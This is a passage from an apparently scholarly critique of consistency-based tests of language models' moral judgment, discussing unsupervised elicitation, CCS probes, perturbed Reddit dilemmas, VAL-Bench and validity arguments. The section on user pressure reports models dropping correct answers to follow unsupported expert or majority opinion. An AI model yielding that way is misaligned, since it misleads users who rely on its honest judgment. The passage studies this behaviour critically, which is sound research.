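An evaluator of moral judgment can't fill in such a table without already knowing which models are good. Paleka and colleagues could measure the relation between consistency and accuracy because they could check answers against events. For moral questions, an evaluator could measure it on settled cases, using an answer key backed by arguments, but would have to assume that the same relation holds for disputed cases.

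### Recovering labels from coherence

Some researchers have used coherence to produce correct labels rather than to score a finished model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with a pretrained model that hasn't had chatbot training. They give it unlabelled items, such as claims that may be true or false, and search for the set of labels that fits together best. The score for a set of labels is

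*U* = α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled items) − (number of contradictions),

where *x*ᵢ is an item, *y*ᵢ is its label, and α sets how much the sum counts relative to the contradictions. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can predict each label after seeing the rest. The contradictions are simple ones. For instance, if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't also be better than A.

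The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. The program then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score so the search doesn't get stuck.

In two tests, models trained on their own labels did about as well as models trained on correct or human labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. In the other test, models chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from single human annotators.

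This is compatible with the reversal argument. If the program swapped every label in the comparisons of replies, so that the worse reply in each pair counted as the better one, the labels would contain no more contradictions than before. But the pretrained model would assign them a lower probability, because it learned from its training text to associate the word "harmless" with honesty and not with lying. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

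The accuracy of the labels therefore comes mainly from the model's earlier learning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this theoretically by treating coherence as a kind of simplicity. A set of answers is coherent if someone who already had the pretrained model could describe it briefly. The paper describes the search for coherent answers as unsupervised in itself but semi-supervised as part of the full training process.

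Wen and colleagues also tested their method without the ban on contradictions. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. For the comparisons of replies, however, the program nearly always gave every item the same label, which is useless, so the ban was necessary there. The researchers concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason for their success. Most tests of moral consistency look for contradictions between a few answers, so they resemble the less important part of the method.

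The method fails when the model doesn't already have the right concept. The researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. Presumably it judged the poems by some ordinary standard unrelated to the sun.

On ethical questions, a model's most prominent concept may be what most writers approve of. For example, a model trained only on American publications from the 1950s might produce highly coherent labels condemning interracial marriage. The result for helpful and harmless replies doesn't show whether coherence leads to correct moral judgments, because the standard was the majority opinion of four people. Wen and colleagues accept that people must still write the principles a model should follow and check that the model interprets them as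 intended.

### How arbitrary patterns pass

Two years earlier, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had examined a simpler method by Burns and colleagues. It looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing a text. The researcher adds "yes" to a question to make one text and "no" to make another, then trains a small program, called a probe, to read the activations for both. The probe gives a probability *p*⁺ that "yes" is true and a probability *p*⁻ that "no" is true. Training tries to minimise

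(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first square is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, which prevents the probe from answering 50% every time. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things in a model's activations other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Take a feature with no connection to truth, such as whether a question has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* scores

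(*h* − *h*)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the best possible score. They also proved that, for any probe, another one has exactly the same score and sorts the questions in any way we like. (This holds for a slightly corrected version of the formula.) The moral version is the reversal of verdicts on any selection of dilemmas, which leaves a consistency score unchanged.

Their experiments show that the problem can arise in practice. The probes were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and accuracy at sorting the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

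As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the proofs show only that such a probe exists, not that training will usually find it; which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations. On the unaltered reviews, the probes did well, but the researchers still needed some correct labels to decide which of a probe's two groups was "positive" and which "negative", so the reversal problem arises here too.

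Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability overcomes the difficulty. Their method reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with at most 63.0% for Burns and colleagues' method. This is a good reply for questions on which the model has a clear concept of truth. But Farquhar and colleagues expected that more sophisticated methods would still confuse a model's knowledge with its representation of other people's beliefs. Representing what different cultures, political groups and famous people think helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be roughly consistent.

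This is a bigger problem for ethics than for film reviews. A model has probably learned the moral outlooks of utilitarians, Catholics, libertarians and many others well enough to answer as any of them would. If it always answered as a strict libertarian, its labels might be as predictable from one another as if it always answered as a utilitarian. Coherence would then show that the model had kept to one outlook, but not that the outlook was right.

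Scores that correlate across questionnaires can mislead in a similar way. Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores on one questionnaire also tended to have higher racism scores on another (a correlation of 0.47), as psychological theory predicts. This correlation does not show that the questionnaires measure real prejudices, because the more biased models tended to appear less biased on these same questionnaires.

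### Coherent agents with terrible values

Some philosophers have argued that full coherence would lead to moral values. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argued roughly that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that they can't consistently value it without also valuing other people's. If she is right, an agent with terrible values always contradicts itself, and a thorough enough test of consistency would find the contradiction.

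Allan Gibbard replied in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999) with the example of a perfectly coherent version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs about what hurts, his plans are consistent, and he never wavers. Unlike most cruel people, he doesn't make excuses that he would reject from anyone else. Gibbard could find no contradiction in this character, who is as bad as anyone could be.

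Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), accepts that such an agent is possible in principle but draws a different lesson. She thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, though other people would still have every reason, given their own values, to stop him. She makes this easier to accept by pointing out how strange he would be. Real cruel people usually also want friendship, respect or safety, and their cruelty conflicts with those aims. On her view, pointing out inconsistencies can often change a real person's mind, because real people have many values to appeal to, but it would not change the mind of someone who has only one.

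Street and Korsgaard disagree about whether coherence guarantees good values, but neither gives an evaluator much reason to treat a consistency score as evidence of good values. Korsgaard means coherence across everything an agent values and does. A model that gives the same verdict on a reworded dilemma or reordered options has shown far less coherence than that.

A model that always recommends the option that causes more suffering in two-option dilemmas would easily pass those consistency tests. Rewording a dilemma, renaming a character or adding an irrelevant detail wouldn't change which option causes more suffering, so the model's verdicts would never change. If we reversed them all, we would have a model that always recommends the option that causes less suffering, with the same score. To say which of the two models judges better, an evaluator needs the premise that suffering is bad.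 Hardly anyone would dispute that premise, but it is a moral one, and the evaluator can't get it from the consistency score.

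## Who decides that two cases are morally the same

Invariance tests assume that the change to the question made no moral difference. This is itself a moral premise, and papers often leave it unstated, which makes it harder to see than the premise that suffering is bad. Fluri and colleagues' proof that a broken rule reveals a mistake works only if the true answers follow the rule. Logic guarantees that they do for forecasts about the World Cup, but someone has to judge whether two versions of a moral dilemma deserve the same verdict. If that person wrongly judges that they do, the researcher will record a good answer as a failure.

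### Six kinds of change

Some changes need far more judgment than others. This table runs roughly from the least to the most, with invented examples:

| Change | What someone has to decide | When a new verdict could be right |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | Almost nothing | One option reads "both of the above" |
| Synonyms | Whether both words carry the same blame | "Maria let slip the diagnosis" becomes "Maria disclosed the diagnosis" |
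| Irrelevant detail | Which facts bear on the case | The new detail is that the brother is also the patient's doctor |
| Narrator's viewpoint | What each teller knows, intends and leaves out | The new teller doesn't mention that the patient changed his mind |
| User pressure | Whether other people's opinions are evidence | The people quoted know something that the model doesn't |
| Translation | All of the above, in two languages | The second language forces the translator to add a fact |

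A program can swap the order of two options, and a person can quickly confirm that neither refers to the other's position. A program can also replace words with synonyms, but whether this leaves the case unchanged depends on the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of changing "great" to "superb" in a film review, which may make the review more positive. Moral vocabulary has many such pairs, such as "let slip", which suggests an accident, and "disclosed", which suggests a decision.

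Translation can add facts as well as change the tone. In English, "his brother" leaves open which of the two is older. A translator working into Japanese or Chinese would normally have to choose between the words for an elder and a younger brother, and some readers may think that a patient owes an elder brother more. Translating the text back into English, a common check, might not reveal the problem, because both words can come back as "brother".

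### A rewording that removes consent

Here are two invented versions of Maria's story:

1. A dying patient makes Maria promise not to tell his brother about the illness. The day before he dies, he tells her that he no longer minds his brother knowing. She tells the brother.
2. A nurse promises a dying patient that she will not tell his brother about the illness. She later tells the brother.

Everything in the second version is true of the first, and someone who wanted a shorter, more neutral account might well write it. But in the first version the patient released Maria from her promise, so she did nothing wrong. A reader of the second version has no reason to think that he did, and should conclude that she broke her word to a dying man. Three models might respond as follows:

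| | Verdict on version 1 | Verdict on version 2 | Invariance test | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Not wrong | Wrong | Fail | 2 of 2 |
| Model B | Wrong | Wrong | Pass | 1 of 2 |
| Model C | Not wrong | Not wrong | Pass | 1 of 2 |

The only model that fails is the only one that judges both stories correctly.

Something similar may have happened in a real test. Van Nuenen prints part of a story in which the narrator's former boyfriend had given the narrator a gaming chair and said, apparently after they broke up, to keep it. The third-person version of this passage includes the gift and the remark but not the break-up. Someone who says "keep it" after a relationship ends has clearly given the chair away, but a partner who says it during the relationship may have expected to go on sharing it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on this story, and those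 changes may have been justified unless the rest of the rewritten story restores the timing.

### Rewritten quarrels from Reddit

The chair story is one of 2,939 that Van Nuenen collected from early 2025 posts on a Reddit forum for judging quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote up to 11 altered versions of each. The four models under test then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or requested more information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original story.

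| Type of change | Change | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Alter a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| | Remove a sentence | 7.9% |
| | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Persuasion | Others say the narrator was right | 9.1% |
| | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| | Other party has done this before | 10.6% |
| | Narrator denies doing wrong | 11.0% |
| | Others say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
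| | Narrator admits a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1% |
| Viewpoint | First person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| | Third person | 27.3% |

To measure random variation, the study gave each model the original stories three times. The verdicts varied for 3.9% of stories with GPT-4.1 and 13.4% with DeepSeek V3, and the average across the four models was 8.3%. Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, so Van Nuenen concludes that these changes had little effect beyond chance.

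That conclusion overstates how stable the models' verdicts are. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 7.3% of the stories with surface changes, nearly twice its baseline. The baseline is also too high for this comparison, because it counts a story if any of three runs differs, whereas a changed verdict after a surface change depends on a single new run. If each run had a 3% chance of producing an unusual verdict, about 9% of sets of three would contain one, but a fourth run would differ from the usual verdict only about 3% of the time. A comparable average baseline is probably between 3% and 6%, so surface changes seem to have a small effect beyond the variation between runs.

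The extra flips aren't necessarily mistakes. In one story about body image, the sentence that Gemini removed as inessential gave the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three models changed their verdict without it, and a person might too.

Many flips occur on stories where the model was already undecided. For 200 of the stories, each model gave 15 verdicts per story. The study measured how divided these verdicts were by applying SaGE's scaled entropy to the shares of the five possible verdicts. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that splits 12 to 3 between two verdicts scores about 0.31. The correlation between this score and how often the model's verdict flipped ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are more trustworthy because they come from an analysis that used separate runs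 to measure uncertainty and to count flips. Squaring the lower correlations shows that initial uncertainty accounts for only about 5% to 24% of the variation in flipping between stories. The remaining variation has other causes, which may include what the rewriting did to the story.

The persuasion changes add possible evidence, as Van Nuenen acknowledges. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" tells the reader something about their conduct. Even a change of tone can matter. One man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When Gemini replaced his question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Both versions describe the same events, but a man who wonders whether he overstepped shows more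 concern for his girlfriend than one who is sure he didn't, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that affects his share of the blame.

The viewpoint result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The first-person and third-person versions flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, but viewpoint itself may explain only a small part of that. The original posts are already in the first person, yet the first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person version flipped only six points more. Gemini had removed the forum's slang, and the researchers had also changed the instructions and answer labels. The original question was whether the narrator was "the asshole", while the new labels were about who was "at fault". Someone can be at fault over a small matter without deserving the ruder word, so the two questions can have different right answers.

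The instructions can affect the verdict. On 100 unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system message, which developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5%. It's hard to see what could justify a new verdict when the story is the same, so this is much stronger evidence of a defect than the viewpoint result. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface changes, because this sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, over half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and models changed those least often.

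Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But a story can keep its core conflict and still lose the fact that decides who was in the right. The reviewers agreed much less about whether the rewrites had introduced unintended changes. One saw such changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and the published agreement rate implies that only one rewrite was in both groups. At least one reviewer therefore saw an unintended change in about a quarter of the sample. Most of these changes were probably minor, since both reviewers passed 94 rewrites overall.

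### What makes a detail irrelevant

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took more care to choose material that shouldn't matter. They tested whether a pleasant or unpleasant experience affects models' moral judgments, as some psychologists have claimed it does in people. They preceded each dilemma with a short account of an experience, such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell.

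The accounts came from a collection that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. The ratings cover only mood, so the researchers judged moral relevance themselves. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson. For the MoralChoice dilemmas, they put the word "Later" between the account and the dilemma to separate the two events. They ran each of these dilemmas with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for the first option couldn't explain the effect.

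In MoralChoice's clear cases, unpleasant accounts made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, less likely to choose the action that follows a common moral rule, by more than 30 points on average. Most of this drop probably had little to do with mood, because pleasant and neutral accounts also lowered the probability. The largest difference between the effects of unpleasant and neutral accounts on any model was just over 10 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect in several of the tests.

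The case for calling a detail irrelevant is strong when one action is clearly right. If the choice is between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them, a bad smell earlier in the day can't make it right to drive on. The case is weaker for close dilemmas, where a small consideration could reasonably decide the matter.

Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on how the model interprets the question. In one piece of written reasoning, Qwen3 4B noted that the user's roommate didn't value cleanliness, so the user might be in a bad mood. That is relevant to predicting what the user will do, but not to deciding what the user ought to do. The model may have misread the question instead of misjudging the dilemma, which would be a different fault. Shaw and colleagues describe moral irrelevance as "highly subjective and contextual" and don't claim that their accounts are irrelevant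 for every purpose. Kilov and colleagues went further with MORPH-1K and had two experts check the details added to 30 of its stories.

### How many alarms are false

To find out how often a broken rule reveals a real fault, someone has to read the questions and answers. Three of the researchers did this by hand for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. In 62% of the cases they checked, the broken rule revealed a real fault, so about 38% were false alarms. The introduction calls the average of around 60% a "true positive (FP) rate", although FP normally stands for false positive, but the results section makes clear that the figure is the share of real faults. The results section also gives the number of cases checked as 967, while the introduction gives 937, but the difference is so small that it could hardly change the conclusion.

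The 38% is the share of false alarms among the failures the researchers checked, not among all the failures in the study, because they checked the same number from each combination of model, task and type of change, however often it failed. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report in *LLMORPH*, a description of the testing program they used, that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the task and the type of change.

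Faulty rewriting was the most common cause. For example, the program was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. In other cases the program failed to detect that two answers were equivalent, or that both were correct. For instance, "son" and "successor" could both be correct answers to a question about how Charles II was related to Charles I.

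Repeating a test doesn't reliably expose these errors. The researchers reran the failed tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewriting, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults, probably because the same badly rewritten question produces the same misleading difference each time. Keeping only the most persistent failures could therefore increase the proportion of this kind of false alarm.

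These tests covered ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, so 38% isn't an estimate for moral dilemmas. Someone checking Maria's story has to notice that the patient's change of mind is missing and judge that it matters, whereas checking the Chile question only requires knowing how to spell "capital".

### Pressure toward right and wrong answers

Tests of user pressure usually assume that a model should keep its answer, even though the user is sometimes right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore applied pressure toward both right and wrong answers. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. A note before the question said, without giving a reason, that leading experts or a large majority of respondents favoured one option.

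They measured how often a model dropped an answer that matched the key when the note opposed it, and how often it dropped an answer that didn't match when the note supported the key. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio above 1 if the model accepts good corrections more readily than bad ones. These are the averages for the most forceful notes:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
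|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that matched the key | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Dropped a matching answer | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Dropped a non-matching answer | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Average of the models' ratios | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions, models follow pressure whether or not it improves their answers. The first row of the table gives a reason to doubt this, because even GPT-4o matched the moral key only 48.6% of the time, while random guessing between two options would match it 50% of the time.

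Suppose someone had written the moral key by tossing coins. Whether a model's first answer "matched" would be random, so the model would be about equally likely to drop matching and non-matching answers. Its ratio would be close to 1 however well it could tell good advice from bad. The factual results suggest that the same thing can happen outside ethics. The two models with the lowest factual scores, 53.0% and 57.8%, had ratios of 1.05 and 0.97, while GPT-4o scored 84.7% and had a ratio of 3.26. (Two Qwen models don't fit the pattern, with scores above 70% and ratios below 1.)

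Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same initial answer, to exclude ambiguous cases. But their published counts imply that the models matched the moral key on only about 51% of those questions too. That is a reason to check the key and the way the questions were converted to two options. Kim and Flanigan say they don't treat the ETHICS labels as moral truth, but their ratio uses those labels to determine which changes are improvements.

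Another of their results is useful regardless of the key's quality. When they instructed the models to evaluate questions independently of other people's opinions, the rate of dropping moral answers that matched the key fell from 37.1% to 16.3%, and the rate for answers that didn't match fell from 36.8% to 17.2%. The models had become harder to move in either direction, but a researcher who tested only misleading pressure would have reported a large improvement.

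Whether the models should have changed their answers at all depends on what counts as evidence. The opinions of unnamed experts who give no reasons are weak evidence about a fact, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should accept a moral view on authority. But if a user pointed out that the patient had released Maria from her promise, a model would be wrong to ignore that reason.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

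A test also needs changes that should alter the answer, like Haas and colleagues' surprise party. Otherwise it can't expose a program that answers "wrong" to every question. Testers of ordinary language tasks already use such changes. In the catalogue of 191 relations, a different answer is the second most common expected result, after an unchanged one.

Let *s* be the share of pairs on which a model changes its verdict although it should stay the same, and *c* the share on which it changes its verdict when it should. The difference,

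*D* = *c* − *s*,

is zero for a program that never changes its verdict. It is also zero on average for a program that changes its verdict at random, because such a program is equally likely to do so for both kinds of pair. These invented models show what the score can and can't detect:

| | Changes when it shouldn't (*s*) | Changes when it should (*c*) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
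| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Attentive model | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Attentive model with every verdict reversed | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

Reversing every verdict leaves this score unchanged too. To tell the two models apart, the researcher must specify which way the verdict should change. When the patient releases Maria from her promise, telling his brother should become less wrong. The attentive model's verdicts usually move that way, while the reversed model's move the opposite way. Fluri and colleagues' bail test also has an expected direction, since a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect.

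A test with a direction can therefore detect some bad values that an ordinary consistency test would miss, but only because the researcher has supplied a moral premise. In Maria's case, the premise is that a person can release someone from a promise. That premise is much less controversial than a verdict on whether she may break the promise without his consent, and the researcher can defend it without settling that question.

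### The judgment that remains

Invariance tests require people to judge whether a change to a case matters morally, instead of whether a verdict is right. This isn't always less work. Making eleven changes to each of 2,939 stories would produce more than 32,000 new texts, and checking them all would mean reading about 11 times as many stories as writing an answer key for the originals. Invariance tests save much work only if a researcher can approve a whole class of changes at once, as with option order, or if a small sample shows that the rewriting is reliable. Viewpoint changes and translations need closer checking because each text can contain different errors.

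The second question is usually less controversial. People who disagree about whether Maria may speak can agree that her name doesn't matter. But they won't agree about every detail, because moral theories differ over which facts are relevant. Suppose one version says Maria promised to keep the secret, and another says only that the patient hoped she would. A deontologist would say the promise creates a duty that the hope doesn't, while a utilitarian would say the promise matters only if it affects what happens to people. A researcher who expects the same verdict on both versions has taken a side in that dispute.

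It would be better to ask several people, before they see any model's answers, whether the difference between the two versions is a reason for a different verdict, and why. Having them judge both versions isn't enough, because people's verdicts also change with the order of the cases, so a change in verdict doesn't prove that the difference is relevant. The researcher could then report results separately for pairs where everyone said the difference gave no reason for a different verdict. Where people disagree, as Van Nuenen's two reviewers did about unintended changes, a change in the model's verdict is weak evidence of a mistake.

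## How papers pass from consistency results to claims about human values

Even a carefully built consistency test gives a modest result, such as "the model kept its verdict on 80% of the pairs that our reviewers considered equivalent". Most readers would rather know whether the model has good values. A researcher can go from reporting consistency to making claims about the model's values without publishing a wrong figure, because the change is in the wording. This can happen when researchers name the metric, choose an answer key, combine their results into one score or write the title and abstract, or later when other people cite the paper.

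We can't say how common this is without a count. The closest we have is a broader review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found patterns that undermine the claims built on these benchmarks, in what the benchmarks measure, the tasks they use and how they score answers. Such benchmarks need what the reviewers call construct validity, which means that a measure represents what matters about the thing it is supposed to measure. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it gives a good reason to check papers on values but doesn't estimate how many of them claim more than their results support.

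### From a score to a claim

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed argument-based validation, a method for checking which conclusions a score supports, and described it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester lists every inference needed to get from what the test-taker did to the intended conclusion, then looks for evidence for each one. Typical inferences are that the marks describe the answers correctly, that similar questions would have produced a similar score, and that the score predicts what the person does outside the test. More ambitious conclusions need more inferences. A teacher who concludes only that a pupil spelled 18 of 20 words correctly needs hardly any.

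Suppose, in an invented test, that a model takes the same side on 700 of 1,000 pairs of questions about public disputes. These are some conclusions that a researcher might draw:

| Conclusion | Premise it adds | Evidence for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the same side on 700 of these pairs | Whoever marked the answers read them correctly | People mark a sample of the answers |
| It would do so on about 70% of similar disputes | These 1,000 disputes are typical | A random sample of disputes |
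| It takes stable sides in ordinary use | It writes elsewhere much as it writes in the test | Longer answers and real conversations |
| It has human values | A stated group of people takes the same sides | Those people's answers |
| It has good values | The sides it takes are defensible | A defended moral standard |

A researcher could have excellent evidence for the first three premises and none at all for the last two.

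The premise about ordinary use is also open to doubt. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared the values that five models with seven to nine billion parameters favoured in brief reactions with those they favoured in longer answers, and found only a weak correlation. The correlation was similarly weak between longer answers that contained different numbers of arguments. Larger models may be more consistent, but this would need to be tested.

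### Opposed questions about the same dispute

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) shows how wording can claim more than the data support, and also how researchers can narrow the claim. The researchers searched Wikipedia for sections with headings such as "Criticism", "Controversy" and "Lawsuits". A language model then turned each dispute into two questions beginning "Explain why", one for each side. In a dispute about horse meat, the model being tested has to explain why it believes that raising horses for meat is legitimate and, in a separate question, why it believes people are right to be shocked. The benchmark has 115,000 such pairs, and about a quarter of the disputes are political.

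The model under test answers the two questions separately, with an instruction to be honest. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, reads both answers and judges whether they take the same position. Let *a*ᵢ be the agreement between the two answers in pair *i*, from 0 for opposite positions to 1 for the same position. In simplified form, the score for *n* pairs is

score = (100/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ.

Under the guidelines for human annotators, two answers are consistent if both call something wrong, even if they give different reasons. Two neutral answers also count as consistent.

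The score depends heavily on the judge. To create pairs of answers that should agree, Gupta and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write each second answer to fit the first. With an early version of the judging instructions, three candidate judges gave this set 56, 32 and 22 points out of 100. They chose the judge that gave 56, Gemma, and then revised the instructions. They also hired professional annotators in the United States to judge whether pairs of answers agreed, so they could compare Gemma's judgments with people's.

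Validating the judge against human annotations is the right way to show that it reads the models' answers correctly. But the annotators read those answers and didn't give their own views on horse meat or any other topic. A hurried reader could easily mistake this validation for a comparison of the models' values with people's.

### The name of the metric

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system's behaviour fits what people intend or value. In their results tables, Gupta and colleagues use the word for a score of how well a model's two answers fit each other. Both uses are ordinary English, and readers can easily miss the change of meaning.

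The names of the sets used to check the judge have the same ambiguity. One set, "unaligned-0", contains answers from a model that had no chatbot training and argued for whichever side the question favoured. DeepSeek-R1 completed another set, "aligned-100". If the first answer in one of that set's pairs had defended forced marriage, the second would have too, and the pair would have counted as aligned.

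The name "alignment" makes it seem unnecessary to argue for a link between the measure and human values. The researchers would have needed that argument if they had called the measure a "same-position rate".

A further analysis in the paper examines which values the answers express, which is closer to the question of whether the models have human values. A language model labelled each answer with values such as "prioritizing accountability" or "evading accountability". The researchers compared how often each value appeared with how often the questions would lead one to expect it, using the Pearson residual

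*r* = (*O* − *E*)/√*E*,

where *O* is the observed count and *E* is the expected one. If the questions suggest 100 appeals to accountability and a model makes 130, the residual is +3. If it makes 70, the residual is −3.

These residuals show that even the model without chatbot training favoured several values that Gupta and colleagues consider morally good, including accountability and equity. But to measure alignment with a single number, the researchers used a statistic based on the squares of the residuals. Residuals of +3 and −3 both contribute 9, so a model that avoided accountability could score as well as one that favoured it. The expected counts also come from the questions, which include arguments for both sides of every dispute. A large deviation therefore shows that a model has definite leanings, but not whether people share them.

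### Refusals and the single score

Suppose a model refuses to take a side on any of the 115,000 pairs. Both answers are neutral every time, so *a*ᵢ = 1 for every pair and the score is (100/115,000) × 115,000 = 100. These four invented models, each tested on 100 pairs, show what else the score combines:

| Model | Same side twice | Neutral twice | Opposite sides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
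| Usually takes humane positions | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Takes the reverse of those positions | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Argues for whichever side the question favours | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The highest-scoring model has expressed no values. Kilov and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with MORPH-1K, where a generic list of moral considerations would count as perfectly stable.

Real models don't refuse everything, but neutral answers may still affect their ranking. In one of the paper's tables, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and Qwen3 235B scored 57.4, both with reasoning. Claude refused both questions in 2.3% of pairs, and in another 15.0% it answered both by saying it had no information about the dispute. For Qwen, the two figures total 0.6%. If all these pairs counted as full agreement, removing them would lower Claude's average to about 62 and Qwen's to about 57, shrinking the gap from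 11 points to less than 5.

A reader can do this calculation because Gupta and colleagues publish the rates of refusal and missing information beside the main score. They also say that models that rely heavily on refusals often avoid expressing values. Someone who takes only the main score from the table leaves out both the rates and this caveat.

Low scores are more informative. In the same table, GPT-5 scored 26.4 and DeepSeek-R1 12.6, so DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed opposite positions depending on the question. Those positions can't both be its honest view of the same dispute. But the instructions for writing the questions describe them as interview questions for people who already hold each view, and a model might take one as a request to speak for that side. Deciding whether it should answer both the same way requires another judgment about which changes to a question should matter.

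### A title and abstract that changed

The October 2025 version was titled *Measuring Value Alignment in Language Models*. According to the last sentence of its abstract, the benchmark allows comparisons of how reliably language models "embody human values". In the method section, however, the researchers acknowledged that a high-scoring model may hold values many people find undesirable. Both statements can be true only if "human values" means any values a human might hold, and few readers of the abstract would take it that way.

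In January 2026, Gupta and colleagues changed the title to *Belief Consistency as a measure for Value Alignment in Language Models*. The new abstract says that they measure the consistency of the beliefs a model expresses, and it ends with the narrower claim that the benchmark measures "necessary conditions for value alignment". The revision is an improvement, but the new title still claims slightly more than the abstract does, because a condition that good and bad models can both meet doesn't measure how good a model is.

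The researchers have a reasonable defence of the method itself. People don't agree on one set of values, so a benchmark that marked one side of each dispute as correct would mostly measure agreement with whoever made it. Conservatives and socialists can both use a consistency score. Snoswell and colleagues recommend consistency tests for much the same reason. Gupta and colleagues add that inconsistency is harmful whatever one's values are. If a chatbot tells one user that a pipeline is necessary and another that it is reckless because they phrased the question differently, their beliefs will come to depend on phrasing instead of evidence.

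I think this defence succeeds for the January abstract and fails for the October one.

Like other consistency scores that don't depend on which side a model takes, this one can't show whether people share the model's values. Not all the disputes have two respectable sides. The collection includes forced marriage, and a model that defended it in both answers would get a perfect score for that pair.

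The October claim needed a further premise, that models with steady positions hold the same positions as people. To test that premise, a researcher could ask a representative sample of people in a named country to take sides on a few hundred of the disputes, chosen at random, and compare their answers with each model's. If groups of people disagree, the researcher can report how closely each model matches each group without declaring any group right.

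### GPT-4 as the source of the key

When researchers do use an answer key, the paper's title may not reflect where the key came from. In *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out whether models know which values their answers express and why. They started from ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys in 20 countries. GPT-4 then generated the questions, a baseline answer for each value, and a reason why each answer expresses that value.

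The test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question.
2. It picks the baseline answer that it considers closest to the value in its own answer.
3. GPT-4 scores how similar the two answers are in value, which the researchers call "know what".
4. The model explains its choice, and GPT-4 scores how similar the explanation is to the baseline reason, which they call "know why".

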